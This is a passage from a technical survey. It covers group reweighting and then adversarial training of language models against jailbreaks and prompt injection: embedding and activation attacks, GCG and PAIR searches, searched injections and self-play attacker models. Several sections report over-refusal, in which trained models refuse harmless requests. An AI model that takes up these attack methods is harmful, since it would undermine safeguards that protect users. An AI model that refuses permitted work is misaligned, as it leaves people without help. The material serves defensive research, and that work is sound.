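Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading effect theoretically, including when training also adjusts the weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, covered nearly all methods of this type. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is average-loss training.) They considered any algorithm that assigns each example a weight at each step and descends the weighted loss, which includes group DRO. For linear models with more parameters than examples, they proved that if the weights stay above some positive value, the training error goes to zero, and the model's direction converges, then it converges to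 the maximum-margin direction.

In regression with a squared loss, each update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the parameters can move only within their span. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point in that space fits all the data, and every weighting leads to it. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters. They also proved that, for very wide networks, the outputs of a reweighted model and one trained on the average loss become the same.

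Their theorem on regularization explains the results on CelebA. If a wide network with a penalty on parameter changes still reaches a training error below ε, its outputs differ from those of the unpenalized, unweighted network by at most a constant times √ε. A penalty weak enough to allow this close a fit therefore cannot improve performance on the rare group much.

The theory assumes linear or extremely wide models and unlimited training. Networks of ordinary size trained for a finite number of steps can still depend on the weights, as group DRO's result on Waterbirds shows.

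### Why the maximum-margin solution fails rare groups

The maximum-margin classifier tends to do badly on rare groups if the misleading cue is easier to use than the right one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by counting the examples that a model has to memorize.

In Waterbirds, a model that uses the background has to memorize 240 exceptions, made up of 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. If the bird's shape is ambiguous in 10% of the photographs, a model that uses shape has to memorize about 480. Memorizing more examples takes larger parameters, and the maximum-margin solution fits the data with the smallest parameters, so it favours the background. In a simplified linear model, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the squared length of the parameters grows with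 the number of exceptions if the model uses the background, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses shape. If the exceptions are rare enough, a large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without spare parameters, trained on the same data with equal weight for each group, has a worst-group error below one quarter.

They also varied the size of real networks, again giving each group equal weight. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst-off training group and 25.6% of the corresponding test group. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of that test group, even though their average test error was lower than the smallest network's. So the failure occurs in models that fit all their training data, while in a model that can't, the weights determine which errors it makes.

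### Removing data, retraining the last layer and changing the loss

If the memorization argument is right, discarding most of the common examples should help. If every group in Waterbirds has 56 photographs, a model that uses the background has to memorize 112 of the 224, compared with about 22 for a model that uses shape. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that with this subsampling, larger networks did better on the worst-off group instead of worse. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weights. Their average errors were similar. Byrd and Lipton had earlier found that subsampling a class changed a network's predictions when weighting did not.

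In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst test group was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight in its last layer. Their method keeps the rest of the trained network and fits a new last layer on a small held-out dataset with groups of equal size.

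The table shows the worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues report. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups are based on the people a comment mentions.

| Method | Group labels needed for | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | nothing | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Subsampling | training and validation data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
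| Group DRO | training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Training a new last layer matches group DRO on three of the four datasets, with far fewer group labels and only minutes of training. On these benchmarks, then, most of the benefit of a min-max game over the whole network comes from adjusting one layer. Retraining on examples that the network had already fitted worked much less well than retraining on held-out data. The method also works only if the network has learned the right features. When Kirichenko and colleagues paired a very simple cue with a hard one that always agreed with it, the hard one was sometimes impossible to recover. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and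 concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues kept the weights and changed the loss. They attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss and replace it with a tail that decays as 1/margin. In the two-example model, the training loss becomes w/a + 1/b. Then a grows at the rate w/a², so a³ is about 3wt while b³ is about 3t, and the ratio a/b tends to the cube root of w. For w = 100, this limit is about 4.6.

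The cube root also means that the usual weights are too small. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, a weight of τ on the rare class gives both classes equal total weight, but under Wang, Chatterji and colleagues' theory the weight should be about τ³. They proved that the test error of a linear model trained with such weights can go to zero in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above one eighth.

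Margin adjustments are a related approach. Adding a constant to a rare class's score only multiplies its exponential loss by a constant, so it acts like a weight and its effect fades in the same way. Multiplying the score has a lasting effect. For example, if the loss on the first example is e^(−a/2), then a ends up twice as large as b. The vector-scaling (VS) loss combines both adjustments.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues compared these methods on 2% of CelebA, a subset with only 33 blond men, and trained every network until it fit all its training data.

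| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 79.6% | 43.1% |
| Logistic loss with weights | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| VS loss | 82.6% | 51.3% |
| Polynomial loss with enlarged weights | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Logistic loss with group DRO | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| Polynomial loss with group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Logistic loss with subsampling | 82.3% | 72.1% |

The new loss restores the effect of the weights, but its gain of 10 points is smaller than the 17 points from group DRO with the ordinary loss. According to the theory, group DRO with the ordinary loss should have had no effect in the long run. Subsampling did best on the worst-off group, though with a standard error of 8.6 points. Early stopping was also competitive. In a separate experiment, stopping training early with a weighted logistic loss gave 84.9% average accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best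 network trained to a perfect fit.

### Group weights in language model training

The same problem arises when language models learn from human preferences, since groups of people may want different answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on prompts with one preferred and one rejected response. Its loss is again the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than a fixed reference model does.

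*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses group DRO to train language models on human preferences. According to *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the method computes a DPO loss for each group's data and trains against the worst-case weighting of the groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) needs no groups. Its adversary can choose any distribution of prompts within a fixed distance of the training distribution, which amounts to moving a limited share of the probability from easy prompts to hard ones. The convergence guarantee is for log-linear models, for which the DPO loss is convex in the parameters, so it does not cover neural language models.

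With a finite dataset, either adversary only reweights training examples, so the argument of Zhai and colleagues applies if the model fits all of its preference pairs. A short fine-tuning run often stops well before that point. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. The MultiNLI results are consistent with this, since group DRO gained about 12 points after three epochs and less than one after 20. I expect group-robust preference training to help in short runs and lose its advantage in long ones, but confirming this would require measuring accuracy on the worst-off group's held-out pairs throughout training.

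*TPO* (2026) makes the DPO loss robust at three levels: group weights, prompts and preference labels. To handle wrong labels, it adds a penalty proportional to the margin m when m is positive, so the margin no longer grows without limit. With a penalty of 0.1m, for example, the loss is lowest at m = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A finite optimum does not by itself restore the influence of the group weights, because a model flexible enough to give every pair its best margin minimizes all the group losses at once, whatever their weights, as in regression with a squared loss.

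Preference data may also be impossible to fit regardless of the model's size. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that human preferences are inherently noisy and that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The group weights then still affect training, but they can favour the wrong group. Suppose that people in group A agree on the better response 60% of the time and people in group B 90% of the time. The lowest possible DPO loss is 0.67 for group A and 0.33 for group B. A model that is indifferent between the responses has a loss of 0.69 on both. Group DRO puts its weight on group A until that group's loss reaches 0.67. Lowering group B's loss below 0.67 does not improve the objective, so the model can remain almost indifferent on questions where group B has a clear preference. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss before comparing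 the groups would avoid this, but it requires an estimate of how much the people in each group disagree.

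## Language models trained against perturbed embeddings and optimized prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around this training, can still draw out a harmful answer. In min-max training, the adversary creates jailbreaks by altering the prompt to make a harmful answer more likely, and the learner, the language model, trains to refuse anyway. The adversary in group DRO only reweights existing examples, but here it has to find new inputs, and text is much harder to search than images.

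### The cost of searching text

A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary), so it cannot be changed in small steps as an image can. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attack that appends 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ options. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements at each step, runs the model on hundreds of them and keeps the best. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

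R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark of harmful requests, was the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. It trained models on GCG prompts and saved computation by updating the attacks only once every several training steps. Each attacked example still took 2,565 forward passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per weight update on one A100 GPU, so the 2,000 updates of a full run would take about 36 days.

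### Attacks on embeddings and activations

A language model's first layer turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, perturbs these vectors instead of the tokens, so the projected gradient search used on images works again. Let E be the embeddings of a harmful prompt. The adversary looks for

d* = the perturbation d that maximizes log p(harmful answer | E + d),

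where the change to each token's embedding has length at most ε. The learner then minimizes

a [log p(harmful answer | E + d*) − log p(safe answer | E + d*)] − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt).

The learner computes the last part, the utility term, on a separate set of harmless prompts, and the weight a balances it against the other parts. The safe answer is always the same one-sentence refusal. The search takes ten gradient steps. Each update takes 3.2 seconds, so a run of 780 updates takes about 42 minutes.

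The game is not quite zero-sum because the adversary raises the probability of the harmful answer, while the learner's loss also depends on the probability of the safe one. A perturbation that makes the model produce nonsense would raise the learner's loss without making the harmful answer more likely, so the adversary's objective does not favor it. Danskin's theorem therefore does not apply exactly, even if the adversary fully optimizes its objective.

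For their 7-billion-parameter models, Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 7.5% of the average embedding length. The embeddings of different tokens usually lie much farther apart than that, so almost no perturbed prompt corresponds to a different text. A model that resists every allowed perturbation is therefore not guaranteed to resist jailbreaks written as text.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value, 0.0075, corresponds to a sample of only four models, all variants of Google's small Gemma model. In the same experiments, fine-tuning without any attack did not improve robustness, and training against an attack with one full-size step gave about as much robustness as training against ten steps. Image classifiers trained with one such step often collapse, but these runs of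 a few hundred updates may have been too short for that to happen.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an adversary that perturbs the hidden activations at four layers, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt. They trained Llama 3 8B against this attack and an embedding attack together. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training, and GCG's success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 61.3% instead of 63.9%. On Llama 2 7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

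### What the utility term does

The utility term does not contain the perturbation, so it affects only the learner and leaves the adversary's best response unchanged. Without it, a model that refuses every prompt solves the game, because refusing is safe whatever the adversary does. Such a model is useless, but it does minimize an objective that rewards only refusal.

Training trades off the utility term against a term that has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability p from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the learner's loss by 6.9a, although the model was already safe enough on that prompt. R2D2 used −log(1 − p), which levels off at zero as p falls. When p is 0.01, the slope of this loss with respect to log p is about 0.01, compared with 1 for the term in CAT. This should protect usefulness, but Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model that was both robust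 and useful when they tried it. They kept log p and added cut-offs meant to stop training from pushing either answer's probability too far.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no utility data. It measures how much more the model under attack prefers the safe answer than the original model did on the unattacked prompt, and penalizes the squared distance between this margin and a fixed target. The loss also rises when the margin exceeds the target, so training does not reward ever firmer refusals.

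Common tests such as MMLU can easily miss over-refusal because they usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's turn and that chat models always receive in use. The R2D2 model did well on such tests, but with the template it refused many harmless requests. It refused to tell a story when the request was a command but complied when the same request was a polite question, and harmful requests showed the same pattern. The model had learned to recognize the grammar of the training prompts, most of which were commands, so it was less useful and less safe than its scores suggested.

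### Robustness and usefulness on six models

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why embedding attacks protect against text. They studied a simplified transformer without nonlinearities. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to one more. During training the adversary perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time it changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. The error under attack is at most of order

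(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (sum of σᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on embeddings does protect against changes to the input in this model.

The solution behind the bound shows that the linear model becomes robust by shrinking its predictions toward zero. With one input dimension, many examples, inputs of variance 1 and an embedding weight of 1, the trained model outputs the correct answer multiplied by about 1/(1 + ε²), which is a half at ε = 1 and a tenth at ε = 3. For large ε it ignores its prompt and predicts nearly zero, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The constant in the bound is of the same order as the error of a model that always predicts zero.

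Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with CAT and with their variant, ER-CAT, which penalizes differences between the singular values of the embedding matrix. The table shows GCG's success rate on 100 harmful requests, averaged over five attempts each, and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older reference model.

| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
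|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

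CAT made every model more robust to GCG without training on any prompts found by search, but it also made every model less useful. Mistral's answers went from clearly better than the reference model's to clearly worse. These changes took only 60 updates, with 56 harmless prompts in each batch of 64. Fu and Wang had already loosened the cut-offs to preserve usefulness. With the original cut-offs, Vicuna's win rate was 23.6%, though Llama 3.1 did better with them (52.5%).

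ER-CAT nearly doubled the win rates of Vicuna and Mistral, but the experiment does not show that the penalty was responsible, because ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial loss at a = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. A weaker adversarial term should by itself preserve usefulness and somewhat reduce robustness. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna did rise, from 7.8% to 16.0%. Changing the strength of the penalty had little effect on either measure.

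### A second adversary that reweights prompts

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all harmful prompts, so a few prompts on which the model stays vulnerable hardly count. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, adds an adversary that shifts weight towards them. It may choose any weighting within a fixed distance r of the uniform one, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an adversarial loss L on each prompt, the learner then minimizes

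λr + (λ + κ) log(average of exp(L/(λ + κ))),

plus the utility term if the base method has one. Here κ is a small constant for numerical stability, and λ controls how sharply the weights favour the hardest prompts. Each prompt's weight is proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)). If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one counts about 7.4 times as much when λ + κ = 1 and 1.2 times as much when λ + κ = 10. The best λ solves a convex problem in one variable, so the program can find this adversary's best response at every step. The embedding attack remains approximate.

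The next table compares each method with and without WARDEN. Attack success is the average over four kinds of attack, including GCG, on 40 harmful requests. The last two columns show how many of 40 simple harmless requests the model answered.

| Model and method | Choice of λ | Attack success without | With WARDEN | Harmless answered without | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | solved each step | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
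| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | solved each step | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | solved each step | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | solved each step | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | learned with the model | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |

The improvement on Mistral is large and has little downside, but on Zephyr the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. The harmful prompts that the model still answers may be the ones most like ordinary requests. If so, giving them extra weight would teach the model to refuse ordinary requests too.

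The smaller gains may be noise. With 40 requests, one success changes a rate by 2.5 points, and retraining the same method can change it much more. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the published CAT version of Llama 3 and on 22.5% against the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained from the public code. Only the retrained version served as the baseline for WARDEN. In their tests on Llama 2, robustness clearly failed to transfer from embeddings to text, since GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time both before CAT and after retraining with it.

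### Searched attacks against prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads. A secure agent carries out the user's task as if those instructions were absent. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes it practical to train against injections found by search. One language model proposes eight injections, the current learner responds to each, and another model scores how far each response follows the injection. After 30 such rounds, the learner trains on the highest-scoring of the 240 attempts. The proposing and scoring models are commercial models that stay fixed during training and handle many requests in parallel. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

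Chen and colleagues also changed the learner's loss. DPO compares the learner's preference for the secure answer with that of the undefended model on the same input. If the input contains an injection, the undefended model prefers the wrong answer, so even a weak learner compares well. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's preference on the clean input. Suppose the log-odds of the secure answer are 5 for the undefended model on the clean input, −10 for the undefended model under attack, and 0 for the learner under attack. With DPO's scale factor at 0.1, the margin is 1 under DPO and −0.5 under SecPO, and the size of the gradient is proportional to 0.27 and 0.62 respectively. SecPO's gradient is therefore more than twice as large on an input where the injection sways the undefended model. CAPO also takes its reference from the unattacked prompt, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that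 using the attacked prompt made training unstable.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. The genetic and tree searches had up to 800 attempts per example, and the trained attacker had ten. Training used none of these three attacks.

| Training | Fixed injections | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, DPO loss | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
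| Searched injections, DPO loss | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched injections, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Usefulness hardly changed, with average scores on six ordinary benchmarks of 46.9% before training and 47.5% after the full method. One reason may be that the target is the undefended model's own answer to the clean input. This answer differs for every example, so a model that always refused would have a high adversarial loss. Jailbreak training in CAT instead rewards the same refusal every time, so a constant answer minimizes the adversarial loss.

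Chen and colleagues then trained the larger Qwen3.6 27B on the saved injections, without searching for new ones. Genetic search succeeded on 93.7% of examples after training on fixed injections, 60.9% after training on the saved ones with DPO, and 13.3% after training on them with SecPO. Because the adversary in this run never responded to the learner, much of the benefit comes from varied, strong examples and not from the min-max game. An adversary that responds may still help, since the smaller model, which trained against fresh attacks, improved more with DPO.

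They also tested six versions of a continuous attack on Llama 3.1 8B, all with the DPO loss. Each inserted ten free embedding vectors into the prompt, either scattered through the injection, between sentences or at its end, and optimized them for five or ten steps. Fixed attacks succeeded against the resulting models 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed injections. Ten steps always gave a lower success rate than five, so the shorter search was too weak, but ten steps also harmed the model more. In the worst case, accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

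This is good evidence that the continuous versions harm usefulness, but weak evidence about their robustness. Fixed attacks are a poor measure of robustness, because the baseline blocks 98% of them but fails against nearly every adaptive search. Training on searched injections with the DPO loss also does worse than the baseline against fixed attacks (2.3% succeed, against 1.8%), although it cuts the success of genetic search by two thirds. Chen and colleagues did not report how the continuous versions perform against adaptive attacks. The experiment used free vectors instead of small changes to every token, so it does not directly contradict the results for CAT.

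### Instability during training

Sheshadri and colleagues could not train stably when they combined R2D2's searched prompts with attacks on activations. Their own method needed regular batches of ordinary fine-tuning and special handling of invalid numerical values, and it was sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

These methods show little sign of the cycling seen in GANs. Like PGD training, CAT and its relatives restart the attack on every batch, and their runs last from 60 to a few hundred updates. R2D2 is a better place to look for cycles because it reuses its attacks between updates.

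The published curves do not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues plot λ and the training loss for Mistral, and the loss falls with occasional spikes, which they call typical of adversarial training. A spike could come from the attack finding a new weakness or from a jump in the weights, and the loss alone does not show which. Chen and colleagues plot the judge's scores for the training search. With the SecPO loss, the search rarely finds an effective injection after step 30 of about 75, even though stronger searches still succeed on 12% of examples at the end. The learner therefore trains mostly on failed attacks for more than half of the run.

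Neither plot tracks robustness to an attack that the model did not train on. In image classifiers, such measurements revealed both catastrophic and robust overfitting. For a chat model, they would also need to include harmless requests at every checkpoint, because if robustness rises while the model refuses more of these requests, training has collapsed in the way the utility term should prevent.

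## Language models trained against a learned attacker

Most of the methods in the last section search for each attack from scratch. A learned attacker is a language model trained to write prompts that make the defender, the model being protected, fail. It keeps its weights between updates, as a GAN discriminator does, so the two players can again cycle. Gradients do not pass through sampled text, so both players usually train by reinforcement learning, which samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

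### Answering the latest opponent or all of them

Suppose a program plays a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock earns two points for beating scissors and the other wins earn one. If it trains against itself and always plays whatever beats its own latest move, it cycles through paper, scissors, and rock forever without improving. Averaging over the cycle also gives a poor strategy, because it plays each move a third of the time, and an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point per round against it.

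Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, instead chooses the best response to the mixture of all past moves. Suppose the history starts with one rock and the program switches moves whenever two responses are equally good. It plays paper three times, scissors twice and rock twice. From then on it repeats four papers, two scissors and two rocks. The moves still cycle, but their average approaches one half paper, one quarter scissors and one quarter rock. No opponent gains anything against that mixture, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

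Fictitious play converges in this averaged sense in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that the method's output is the average policy of the whole population, and that the last policy alone may be easy to beat.

Plain self-play works if any agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if each agent has a rating and the difference in ratings decides the result. It proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some agents balance losses against others. Attack and defence plausibly have both parts. An attacker can become more skilled in general, and it can also exploit a weakness that the defender fixes by reopening an old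 one.

Training against all past opponents equally wastes many games on weak ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a prioritized version that picks opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If each opponent is weighted by the squared probability that the agent fails to win, an opponent the agent beats half the time is picked 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

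### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Double oracle, which *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) traces to McMahan and colleagues in 2003, chooses the mixture of opponents by solving a smaller game. Each player keeps a short list of strategies. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to these lists, and each player then adds to its list a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture. The algorithm stops when neither player can improve.

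In the game above, both lists might start with rock alone. The best response to rock is paper. With rock and paper listed, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three moves listed, the equilibrium is the mixture of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and the algorithm stops. The algorithm had to list every move here, but *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that the equilibria of many larger games use only a small share of the strategies.

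Nobody can compute an exact best response when the strategies are neural networks, so Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to train an approximate one against a mixture of the opponent's saved policies. PSRO then plays the saved policies against each other, records the results in a table and computes the next mixture from it. PSRO is the cycling method from the first example when the mixture puts all its weight on the opponent's latest policy, fictitious play when it weights all saved policies equally, and double oracle when it uses equilibrium weights.

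Lanctot and colleagues also gave every saved policy some minimum probability, because a policy that trains only against equilibrium opponents may do badly in situations those opponents never bring about. The precaution seems relevant to safety training, since real attackers have no reason to play the equilibrium.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to act as both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful or harmless request, then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten prompt. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt and the answer are harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful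 prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker's reward from these terms is the negative of the defender's. Training includes harmless requests so that the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. The theorem assumes that the judge scores every unsafe answer −1 and every safe one at least 0, and that a refusal counts as safe. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium reward would be at most −1. But the defender could then raise its reward to 0 or more by refusing every prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium.

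Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the judge accepts the answer. The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If safe answers to a prompt earn 1 and unsafe answers earn −1, the defender could answer unsafely half the time and still average 0. The attacker would gain nothing by sending that prompt if other prompts already held the defender's average reward to 0.

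The theorem also assumes that each player can change its strategy alone, but Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender share one set of weights, so updating the attacker also changes the defender. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalize the rewards separately for each role, so that the model could learn from opposite signals. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues against sharing weights at all, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is itself an unsafe defender.

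The experiments support training both the attacker and the defender. Prewritten jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training only the defender against fixed prompts, and 37.2% after self-play. Both methods included ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's own answers. Without it, self-play lowered the jailbreak success rate further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on everyday instructions fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

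The gains were smaller against an attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation. It succeeded on 76% of 50 harmful requests before training and on 66% after.

### Why an attacker collapses

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone against a frozen defender. Its attacks narrowed until 86.3% used the same tactic, out of 35 in the classification. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play. The attacker trained alone also kept the intent of the original request in only about 60% of its rewrites.

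This resembles mode collapse in GANs, except that here the adversary collapses onto one tactic. Maximizing reward against a frozen defender leads to this collapse. If one tactic succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, any use of the second lowers the attacker's average reward, so the best response uses only the first. If the defender is also training, the second tactic earns more reward once the defender blocks the first.

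Most methods also penalize the attacker for drifting from its original model, which slows the collapse but does not remove the incentive for it. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β). If one tactic earns 0.1 more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.01.

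### Earlier reports of instability

Paulus and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender models in a system called AdvGame. They gave up the zero-sum objective because an attacker given the negative of the defender's reward could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Instead, they rewarded the attacker when the defender complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

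They compared DPO and GRPO for updating the players. They applied DPO to pairs of outputs ranked by a judge model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of outputs for the same input and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With GRPO, the rewards fluctuated strongly, and the defender's reward on held-out prompts became erratic and declined. The DPO runs were stable. The table shows how often fixed sets of jailbreak prompts succeeded against the Qwen2.5 7B defenders.

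| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO, no weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

GRPO also used separate scores instead of rankings, and DPO did about as badly on average when it used separate scores. Much of GRPO's disadvantage may therefore come from the judge. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit, and they acknowledge that better tuning might improve GRPO.

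Weight averaging made the largest difference. The training procedure samples both the attacks and the answers from running averages of the two models' weights, so each player faces a smoothed version of its opponent. The averaged models therefore generate the training data, whereas in the GAN experiments of Yazıcı and colleagues the average had no influence on training. Averaging also retains some information about past opponents with little overhead and without storing them.

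Training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench. Varied prompts therefore accounted for much of the gain in robustness, even when the attacker never learned to succeed.

### AdvGRPO: a head start for the attacker

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, made GRPO work with two separate models. Their method, AdvGRPO, differs from the unstable version in several ways:

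- The players take turns. One stays frozen while the other trains for ten steps.
- The attacker first trains alone against a frozen GPT-4.1.
- Each player has several rewards. The attacker earns reward for the defender's harmful answers and for prompts that are coherent and keep to the objective. Half of the defender's prompts are harmless, and on these it earns reward for being helpful.
- The program normalizes each reward separately before adding them up, so that one with small variations still counts.

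The head start matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If the defender blocks all eight of a weak attacker's prompts, they all score zero on success, and the attacker learns nothing from that score, although the reward for the prompt itself can still differ among them. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones.

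With the head start, the attacker began with high rewards, which fell as the defender learned. Both models' rewards then fluctuated until they levelled off after about 500 steps, while the defender's helpfulness stayed high. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the version of the defender from the point where the attacker's success levelled off, because further training risked overfitting to a narrow set of attacks.

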